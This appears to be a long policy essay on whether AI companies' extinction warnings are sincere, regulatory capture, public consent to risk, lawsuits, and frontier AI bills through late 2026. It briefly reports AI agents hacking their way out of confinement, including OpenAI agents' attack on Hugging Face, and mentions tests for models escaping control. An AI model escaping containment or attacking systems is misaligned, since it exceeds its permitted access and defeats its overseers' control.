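Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this charge to ABC News in 2026. She said people were once again discussing existential risk while neglecting present dangers, above all military AI systems that already help to kill people. The companies might also prefer to avoid discussing mass surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres.

In a parody, *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, the drone writer Faine Greenwood (2026) imagines a country that neglects the risk of drones hitting passenger jets and instead pays recent graduates handsomely to study superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and learn to fly drones. Greenwood is criticizing where the money and expertise go, which would be a problem even if every graduate's fears were sincere.

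If company leaders sincerely fear extinction, they aren't raising it merely to distract people from AI's present harms, but their warnings could still have that effect. One way to test this is to check whether journalists and legislators spend less time on present harms when they spend more on extinction. Attention is limited, but concern about one danger may also make people more interested in others. More than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey, for instance, thought AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern.

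The line between present and speculative dangers has also moved. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, complains in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios express fear without pointing to any realistic policy. But he grants that one part of the usual story, in which AI systems hack their way out of confinement, is already happening. Amodei cited a real attack by OpenAI's agents as a reason to slow down. On hacking, at least, the warnings draw attention to a present harm. Shoker's argument is stronger on military uses, which fears of a runaway superintelligence do not help us understand.

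Gomez also has a commercial interest in the argument. Cohere sells AI to businesses, and rules about catastrophic risk would bring it costs and few benefits. If a commercial motive were enough to discredit a warning, it would also discredit his reassurance.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Capture doesn't require anyone to lie. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, pointed out in 1983 that American bans on Sunday alcohol sales had two groups of supporters, Baptists who thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers who wanted the bars shut so that they could sell more. At an AI company, the same person may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also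 stand to profit from rules that restrict it.

When a strict rule helps a large firm, it usually does so by imposing fixed costs. Suppose a law requires every developer to buy a safety audit that costs $5 million a year. The audit would take less than a hundredth of one percent of Anthropic's revenue, which is running at about $68 billion a year, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million a year.

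Sacks makes this argument about Amodei's proposals, which include mandatory audits and risk assessments. According to VandeHei and Allen, he called them "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models, and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Safety advocates reply that small models are dangerous too, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

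Part of the disagreement is about how much computation should make a model count as a frontier system. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would set the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. He conceded that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But he objected that the threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He said leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the bill's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

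If Sacks is right about who would pay, this clause is some evidence of capture. But his figure for leading models looks too high. On 4 December Kaplan wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ would therefore exempt most of Anthropic's own models as well as the start-ups. A revenue or spending threshold would separate large companies from small ones more reliably. Anthropic's response to such an amendment would help show whether its warnings are sincere, because the amendment would remove its advantage over start-ups but keep the rules for frontier companies.

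An even better test is whether a company supports rules that would hurt it more than its rivals. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This would directly interfere with Anthropic's plan to have AI do most of the work of building better AI. The wait is longer than the six-week delay Anthropic has already accepted, and developers small enough to be exempt could use the time to catch up. He also wants the government to be able to block training and releases. These proposals are hard to explain as regulatory capture, although a leading company may not mind a delay that holds its closest rivals back equally.

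How a company responds to legal liability would be another good test. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do far more to hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause. Liability costs would grow with the number of customers, so the largest companies would pay the most. A company that welcomed audits but resisted liability would look much more like Yandle's bootlegger than one that welcomed both.

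Sacks has also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government at all. Bolt (2026) reported this challenge approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. The companies answer that slowing down alone mostly hands the lead to somebody else. Sacks sees little reason to slow down. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said the fears were "becoming a panic". He is a venture capitalist, and his industry generally profits when start-ups face fewer rules.

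A rule can favour Anthropic and still be a good rule. Large drug companies can afford clinical trials more easily than small ones, but few people would abolish the trials for that reason. So critics who share the worry about regulatory capture can want opposite things. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues from a free-market position that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), written from the left, calls Trump a fool for thinking that no regulation is needed, but opposes leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

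### Sincere reasoning that favours the reasoner

Most of Alexander's evidence doesn't answer Karpf's charge, because Karpf already accepts that Amodei is sincere. The question is whether Amodei, though sincere, keeps reaching conclusions that are acceptable to his large company. Karpf observes that Amodei asks the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

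Anthropic's wish for everyone to adopt practices it already follows proves little about whether its warnings are sincere. A company that thought a practice was important would adopt it and then ask for a law requiring it, whether or not the law also burdened its competitors. The listing doesn't settle the question either, since it left Anthropic with more money to survive a pause.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises a more general pattern, which he summarises as "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". He is responding to Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026), which defends a fallback plan in case governments cannot agree on the worldwide pause Alexander would prefer. Under this plan, the companies that care most about safety would get as far ahead as possible, then stop together and use their lead to make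 AI safe before a careless rival catches up. Alexander opposes the view that those companies must stop now and that their worried employees must quit. Buterin replies that Alexander's thoughtful plan and an openly domineering one are "basically the exact same thing", because under both, a group that trusts itself builds the dangerous technology first.

Alexander's plan differs from simple racing because it includes a moment when the leaders stop. But the leaders would choose that moment themselves, with a great deal of money at stake. Buterin's objection is strongest here, and the employees who told Mills that they expect profits to win evidently share his doubt. These employees don't dispute the warnings, and they know the people making the decisions better than Alexander or Buterin does.

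The people best placed to notice such reasoning were slow to object to it. The essay *What just happened?* criticises AI safety researchers who accepted arguments about good consequences but almost never called out anyone for misusing them. It adds that the community rarely criticised the companies until recently. Many of those researchers hoped to influence the companies from within or had friends who worked there, so staying silent could seem responsible.

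If a company's reasoning is self-serving, its changes of mind should tend to favour its own interests. An unbiased company would sometimes find that it had been too cautious and sometimes too reckless. Anthropic earlier decided to lead the field and gave up the idea of pausing regardless of what its rivals did, and both shifts allowed it to build more. Amodei's decision in 2026 that the industry must slow down goes the other way, as does the six-week delay. If the next few changes also go against Anthropic's interests, Karpf's charge will be much harder to defend.

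## Who gave the companies the right to decide?

An AI company could be sincere, competent and right about its rivals, and it would still be exposing billions of people to a risk they never agreed to take. A skilled pilot may not take passengers up in an experimental plane without telling them, even if she lands it perfectly. The argument has four premises:

1. Building frontier AI exposes everyone to some chance of death or lasting loss of control, as several of the companies' own leaders say.
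2. People cannot opt out. Someone who has never used Claude or ChatGPT would die in the same catastrophe as somebody who uses them every day.
3. Nobody may impose a grave risk on people who have not accepted it, unless an institution that answers to those people has allowed it.
4. No such institution has allowed this.

If all four are true, the companies should stop imposing the risk until some institution lets them.

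Institutions matter to the argument because requiring everyone's personal consent would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives a car slightly endangers every pedestrian in town without asking them. Legislatures regulate that risk on everyone's behalf with speed limits, driving tests and compulsory insurance, and most people who bear the risk of traffic also get to travel. The risks and rewards of AI are much less evenly matched. AI has made Anthropic's founders billionaires, while a farmer in Malawi who may get nothing from AI for years faces the same risk of extinction.

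The companies can dispute the claim that nobody gave them permission, because in free countries people may generally do whatever the law does not forbid. Nobody needed a licence to invent the spreadsheet, for example. That default works well when courts can make a manufacturer pay for any damage and insurers can cover most of what it might owe. But no court could compensate anybody for human extinction. And according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against the companies, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

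### How a nuclear plant gets permission

Nuclear power also exposes people to a small chance of disaster whether or not they use it. In the United States, nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. To get a licence, the applicant has to provide reasonable assurance that the plant will not endanger the public, and people who live nearby can contest the licence at a hearing.

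The commission also decided how much risk is acceptable. In 1986, after several years of drafts and public comment, it adopted a goal for people living within a mile of a plant: their chance of being promptly killed by a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of their chance of dying in all other accidents. About one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the goal was a risk of no more than about one in two million a year.

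Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade works out at about 1 percent a year, or 20,000 times the nuclear goal. If a single company contributed a hundredth of that risk, its share would still be 200 times the goal. The comparison is rough, because engineers calculate reactor risks from decades of data on pump and valve failures, while Hubinger was judging the likelihood of something that has never happened. But the commission would not license a reactor if the applicant said its engineers could only guess at the risk.

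Frontier AI companies do for themselves most of what Congress asked the commission to do for reactors, so the burden of proof tends to fall on whoever wants to stop. For example, when Anthropic's biology trials proved inconclusive, the company added safeguards and kept releasing models.

Nuclear licensing still left the public exposed to some of the costs of an accident. In 1957 private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per plant, so Congress promised up to $500 million of public money for each accident and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. Victims would have had no right to compensation beyond that. The deal was generous to the industry, but elected representatives voted for it and could have refused.

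Too much caution can also kill people. Coal causes hundreds of times as many deaths as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, so regulators who made reactors slower and more expensive to build may have caused deaths. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Whether or not the order was wise, voters who dislike the new balance between speed and safety can blame the president who issued it.

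### How sure should a company be?

The companies can reply that they do not need permission to make people safer. A passer-by who drags an unconscious man from a burning car does not wrong him by failing to ask first. If a careful company lowers the total risk, as the replaceability argument claims, everyone should want it to exist, including people who have never heard of it.

This reply would be good if someone impartial had checked the claim, but the companies are judging it themselves, with a lot of money at stake. A researcher who resigned from OpenAI after three years has therefore proposed a stricter rule, that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Under this rule, benefits ten times as large as the harms might be enough, but benefits 1.1 times as large would not be, because a small error could reverse the result.

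Critics of the rule thought that a tenfold margin would cripple any honest developer. The researcher partly agreed, and suggested requiring a 95 percent chance that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias. In the earlier example, the company's best estimate is that it removes five percentage points from the total risk. If that estimate has a standard deviation of ten points and the errors follow a bell curve, the company has about a 69 percent chance of making the world safer and a 31 percent chance of making it more dangerous. To be 95 percent sure of making it safer, the company would have to reduce the standard deviation to about three points. No company has published an estimate of its net effect on the total risk.

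Someone who cares only about expected results would still take the 69 percent bet, because it lowers risk by five points on average. The stricter rule is for people who don't trust their own estimates of that average. It might also be better to ask how many knowledgeable people with no stake in the company have examined the decision, and whether they agree, than to argue about the right percentage.

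The same researcher described a debate at OpenAI over the first draft of its safety framework. The draft did not rule out releasing a model that the company had rated "Critical", its highest level of danger. A senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one anyway. Several employees objected, and OpenAI then promised not to release such models unless it first reduced the danger. That was a good outcome, but the possible danger was to all of humanity, and nobody outside the company had a say in the decision.

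### Who should write the rules?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of federal antitrust enforcement, think the concentration of power is a more immediate danger than runaway machines. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), they object that a handful of people, who answer mainly to themselves and their shareholders, make the important decisions about AI. They ask whether those people or democratic institutions will write the rules. They argue that when technology companies last made their own rules, they chose to exploit personal data and amplify misinformation, kept the profits and left society with the harm. Wheeler and Baer want Congress to create an expert federal agency, as it did for railroads and atomic power.

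People who dismiss the risk of extinction can still accept this argument, so it has a wider audience than the argument about imposed risk. Satisfying it would also require less of companies, which could obey a democratic regulator and go on building frontier models.

In *Governing the AI Transition* (2026), Wheeler admits that regulating early has its own dangers, because lawmakers tend to "define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". But he thinks it would be worse to have no rules and let companies act alone in their own interest. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the White House accord of September lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

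The journalist Brian Merchant objects even to companies proposing the rules. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) attacks a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. Merchant calls this "a bad joke" and notes that none of the summer's hacking incidents appears to have reached either threshold.

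Merchant reads the draft as legal permission to risk killing dozens of people. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes further and says that Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. That seems unfair. A law that lets officials evacuate a valley when a dam threatens more than 50 people does not permit the dam's owner to endanger fewer, because ordinary negligence law still applies. Merchant's reading would be much more plausible if the bill also shielded Anthropic from liability, but he only presumes that it would.

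His argument about who chose the numbers is stronger. The nuclear commission set its own safety goal, whereas here a company proposed how dangerous its products must be before the government may step in. Members of Congress can change the figures, and governments often ask an industry for technical advice. But once a bill contains a threshold of 50 people, legislators will probably argue about whether it should be 20 or 100, and spend less time on whether the companies should have to prove their models are safe.

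### The executives' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). No legislature had done so. Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI brought the suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division.

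The suit relies on California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- building AI that improves itself
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

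The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the health or comfort of a whole community, such as a factory that poisons a river. Under this law, private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property. The plaintiffs say the dangers have forced them to divert money and staff from other work.

Much of the complaint's opening quotes the executives themselves. In 2015 Sam Altman said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Last year Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the plaintiffs add. They argue, as quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking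 Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

If the companies tell the judge that the danger is small, they contradict their chief executives and, in Anthropic's case, a statement to investors, but saying it is large would help the plaintiffs. They could avoid both problems by accepting the warnings but denying that stopping five American companies would make anyone safer. They would then have to persuade a judge of the replaceability argument, and the judge could demand evidence for it.

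The quotations are weaker evidence than they seem. Altman's remark is eleven years old, and he went on to mention the great companies people would create in the meantime, so he may have been half joking. Amodei was estimating the danger from AI as a whole, not Anthropic's share of it. The plaintiffs also need a judge to treat a future catastrophe as a present violation of business law. By 13 November, the defendants had not filed a response and the court had not ruled.

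Even if the plaintiffs won, it would be odd for one judge to decide this for the whole world. Public officials have brought narrower cases. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI under the same law over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Bonta answers to California's voters, and his case mostly concerns something that has already happened. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

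### What the companies can answer

OpenAI replied to Florida that governments have an important role in setting safety standards, but that the rules should cover the whole industry. The companies' leaders have asked for such rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want outsiders to test frontier models before release. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Amodei would give the power to block releases to an agency like the one that certifies aircraft. This suggests that his company does not want to keep all the decisions for itself.

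Calling for AI regulation, however sincerely, does not give a company permission to build AI in the meantime. Some of the requests are also modest. The standards body Google proposes in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) would verify "independent, voluntary audits". In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, Public Citizen accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others of warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks while fighting to weaken or block safeguards.

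Legislatures share the blame. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law, and the government's testing centre, CAISI, has $15 million a year but needs $84 million, according to an estimate in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The companies can fairly say that they have no regulator to obey. But New York and California now have safety laws for frontier developers (Hoover Institution, 2026), though neither law requires a licence to build frontier models.

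The White House accord is the best candidate for permission from a national government, because an elected president signed it and voters knew in 2024 that he favoured rapid AI development. But Congress never voted on it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the companies' reports, and that governments of the Global South could only watch. Roughly 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States, so even an act of Congress would represent very few of those at risk. A treaty would come much closer to general consent, but would take far longer.

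People who would benefit from AI have not consented to a delay either. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 15 million more deaths. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, so a year's delay would save lives overall if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. That is a small part of the total risk if Amodei's or Hubinger's estimates are even roughly right, but a large part for someone who thinks the danger is tiny. The calculation counts only people alive today and assumes that developers would use the year well.

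The question of consent remains even if the benefits are large. A dying patient who volunteers for an untested drug accepts a risk to their own health. A company that builds frontier AI to help that patient also exposes the patient's neighbours to its risks, and they may prefer to wait.

Government control has its own dangers. Ackerman wants to nationalise the AI companies because he does not think oligarchs should hold a weapon of mass destruction. Whoever ran the government would then control the most powerful AI as well as the army and the police. According to Fortune (2026), the investor Gavin Baker worries about a partnership in which Anthropic and the US government alone decide who can use very powerful AI.

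A government can license an industry without owning it, as the United States does with the private companies that run most of its reactors. But a regulator needs to be independent of the government's own ambitions. One American agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted. A government that sees AI as a race with China could face the same conflict.

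Some people think the companies should keep most of the responsibility for managing AI risk. City Journal calls self-regulation the most promising path to sensible measures, and Lawfare describes the federally supervised form that FINRA practises and American finance has used for nearly a century. That supervision matters for consent because it lets a public agency overrule a body like FINRA, and the White House accord gives nobody that power.

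### What the public thinks

Opinion polls are some evidence of what people would agree to, though they are no substitute for consent. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 59 percent had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Many apparently want more regulation despite these doubts, since 58 percent worried more that regulation would not go far enough, compared with 21 percent who worried more that it would go too far.

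According to Lawfare, 80 percent of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. Gallup got the same figure in spring 2025 when it asked 3,128 adults whether the government should maintain rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI develops more slowly. Some people who said yes may have been thinking of data security rather than extinction, and it is easy to favour slower progress when the question does not mention what it could delay, such as a cure for cancer. Even if the wording raised the figure considerably, it would be hard to argue that the public has asked the companies to move faster.

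Public opinion of AI had not improved by October 2026, when Merchant cited a new ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which a clear majority of Americans thought AI was bad for society. About two-thirds opposed building data centres. But in another Ipsos poll, cited by City Journal, most Democrats and most Republicans said they did not know which party had the better plan for AI. Politicians can conclude from these polls that voters want rules, but they can't tell which rules voters want.

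Distrust also makes it harder for the companies to slow down. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a possible pause in AI development, and critics attacked the idea within days. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reported for Axios that almost everyone agreed the industry needed oversight, but few trusted the companies or the safety advocates close to them. Investors suspected that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies would preserve their lead. Jensen Huang, who then ran the chipmaker Nvidia, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had embraced open models, which businesses can adapt for themselves. Many of the best open models come from China, and Olson expected businesses that rely on them to revolt if a slowdown led to restrictions.

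Baker told his followers that Amodei was surely sincere, but that his proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence," he wrote. A regulator with no stake in Anthropic could have proposed much the same measures without being suspected of self-interest. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) argues that only swift action by Congress can restore public trust in AI. The companies therefore have a practical reason to want somebody else to decide, even if they reject the moral reason.

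## How have these arguments shaped the law?

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI, but the companies have been telling it what such a law should contain since 2023. They usually start by claiming that developers understand the risks best. A company can make this claim to offer a regulator advice or to ask to keep making the decisions itself, and its speeches often leave unclear which it means. Draft laws are less ambiguous because they have to specify who decides whether a model is safe.

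### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency would set safety standards, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent experts would audit compliance. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

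Six days later, he and two of his co-founders went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They proposed an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and raised the possibility of capping how much frontier capabilities could grow each year. They wanted to exempt less powerful models from both. They also called for strong public oversight of the most powerful models, but admitted they did not yet know how to design it.

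In testimony that July, Dario Amodei warned that AI might help far more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years, and he asked for a testing and auditing regime for powerful models. But he thought the science of testing was still immature, and wanted Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards, to improve it. He used the expertise argument in its most helpful form, treating the government's ignorance as something to fix.

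OpenAI had meanwhile been asking European officials for lighter treatment. The EU was drafting its AI Act, which puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In 2022 OpenAI told officials that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though customers might use it for risky purposes, according to documents obtained by TIME (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. About a week after his Senate appearance, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

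These positions can be reconciled, because GPT-3 was not dangerous in the way Altman told senators future models might be, and a developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose system. But the duties OpenAI resisted in Brussels would have covered products it was already selling, and the licences Altman supported in Washington were mainly for models nobody had built. The final Act, adopted in 2024, did require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

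### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener tried to regulate frontier models directly with SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have sued before any harm occurred.

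In a letter that July, Anthropic asked Wiener to remove most of the provisions that let officials intervene before any harm occurred, arguing that safety practices were changing too fast for the state to prescribe them. It wanted California to judge a company's protocol only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent, so that fear of liability would make companies write good protocols. It also opposed creating a new state agency. Wiener accepted many of these changes, and Anthropic concluded in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed even the weaker version, arguing that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it singled out large models and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

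According to Wiener's office, his next bill, SB 53, followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had convened (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*). Newsom signed it in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the law filled a gap left by Congress.

Much of SB 53 comes from the companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, matched safeguards to them, protected model weights from theft and explained who in the company was responsible. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a policy covering all of these subjects. It also requires them to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. Developers must explain how they decide whether to release a model, but SB 53 neither sets conditions for halting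 development or deployment nor requires developers to set their own, although METR had found such conditions in several of the frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act changed in the same way before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a rewrite that drew heavily on SB 53 and dropped the ban. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's.

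Legislators in both states tried to forbid unreasonably dangerous models, but ended up with laws that make companies publish their own policies and follow them. This outcome strongly favored those who claim that developers know best. It may also have been prudent, since nobody had a reliable test for unreasonable risk. The effect of the laws now depends partly on how officials apply them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will matter for AI governance around the world.

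By June 2026, Amodei considered transparency laws "not enough". He wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had pushed for them because little else seemed possible.

### Lobbying and campaign money

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the industry's influence on academics, and nine mentioned its control of information. Most worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none, rather than the heavy rules that David Sacks fears.

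The study is useful as a list of possible channels, but it is weak evidence of how much each one matters. The researchers questioned only seventeen experts and asked them specifically about capture. The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not whether it changed a law. Agenda-setting does describe the history of SB 53 well. By 2025 legislators were debating what a safety framework should contain, and companies had been writing such documents since 2023.

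Lobbying budgets have grown quickly from a small base. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000 for the same years. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent roughly $26 million that year, although its lobbyists also work on issues other than AI.

Election spending is much larger, and the industry is funding opposing sides. Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single, light federal law in place of state rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.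 By then, Meta had set aside $65 million for state races.

These totals predate most of the midterm campaign, and spending will probably be much higher in the next presidential election. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that an analysis by its publisher, Transformer, found that AI money in 2028 would far exceed the midterm spending.

It isn't clear that the donors' money has achieved what they wanted. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* described in May how opponents of regulation had spent a year disrupting executive orders and stalling a federal law. Meanwhile, Illinois passed its own frontier AI bill, SB 315, which suggests that companies that block a federal law may face more state laws instead.

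### What the companies asked for in 2026

The Trump administration had preferred to leave AI companies alone until that spring, when the unusual hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview changed the debate in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June Amodei asked for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control, or automate AI research. He wanted a federal agency that could block a model from its first day.

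In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a gentler start, with a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. Companies would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped it could be working by the end of the year. Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, as Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that three days after Hassabis published his proposal, news broke that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

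The comparison with FINRA makes the proposal look somewhat stronger than it is. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A body that companies may ignore has no such power. Even as support for the idea grew, Kahn (2026) asked in *A FINRA for AI?* whether it was any good. One advantage is that companies can start sharing models without waiting for Congress. According to Hashim et al., the White House's own step that autumn was the voluntary accord of September, and a White House group called the SI Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

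Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and companies would agree on standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the United States would seek coordination with China. In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he also warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

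The speed limit is the most original of the five. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*, while Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that Anthropic thinks it can wait much longer if its rivals have to wait too. It also suggests that companies will show little restraint without a law, if two weeks is all that the company most willing to wait will accept alone.

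In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in a conservative magazine, Terry (2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Terry complained that Amodei was again asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company.

OpenAI's requests leave more details for others to settle. In June it published a blueprint for federal regulation that would strengthen CAISI, the government's testing centre, and have it measure how far AI is improving itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint lists duties that have to be carried out in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. For example, companies cannot publish comparable test results until someone decides which tests to run and how.

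In November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they did not give a numerical limit or say who would enforce it. If GPT-7 could do a year of a cryptographer's work in an afternoon, for example, nobody could tell from their essay whether it had exceeded the limit or who would act if it had. A general principle can still be a sensible way to begin a debate.

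### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic went furthest in putting its ideas into legal language, but its draft bill was much weaker than Amodei's speeches. Politico published the draft on 16 October, after the company had been showing it to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed that the draft represented the policy framework Anthropic had promoted since June.

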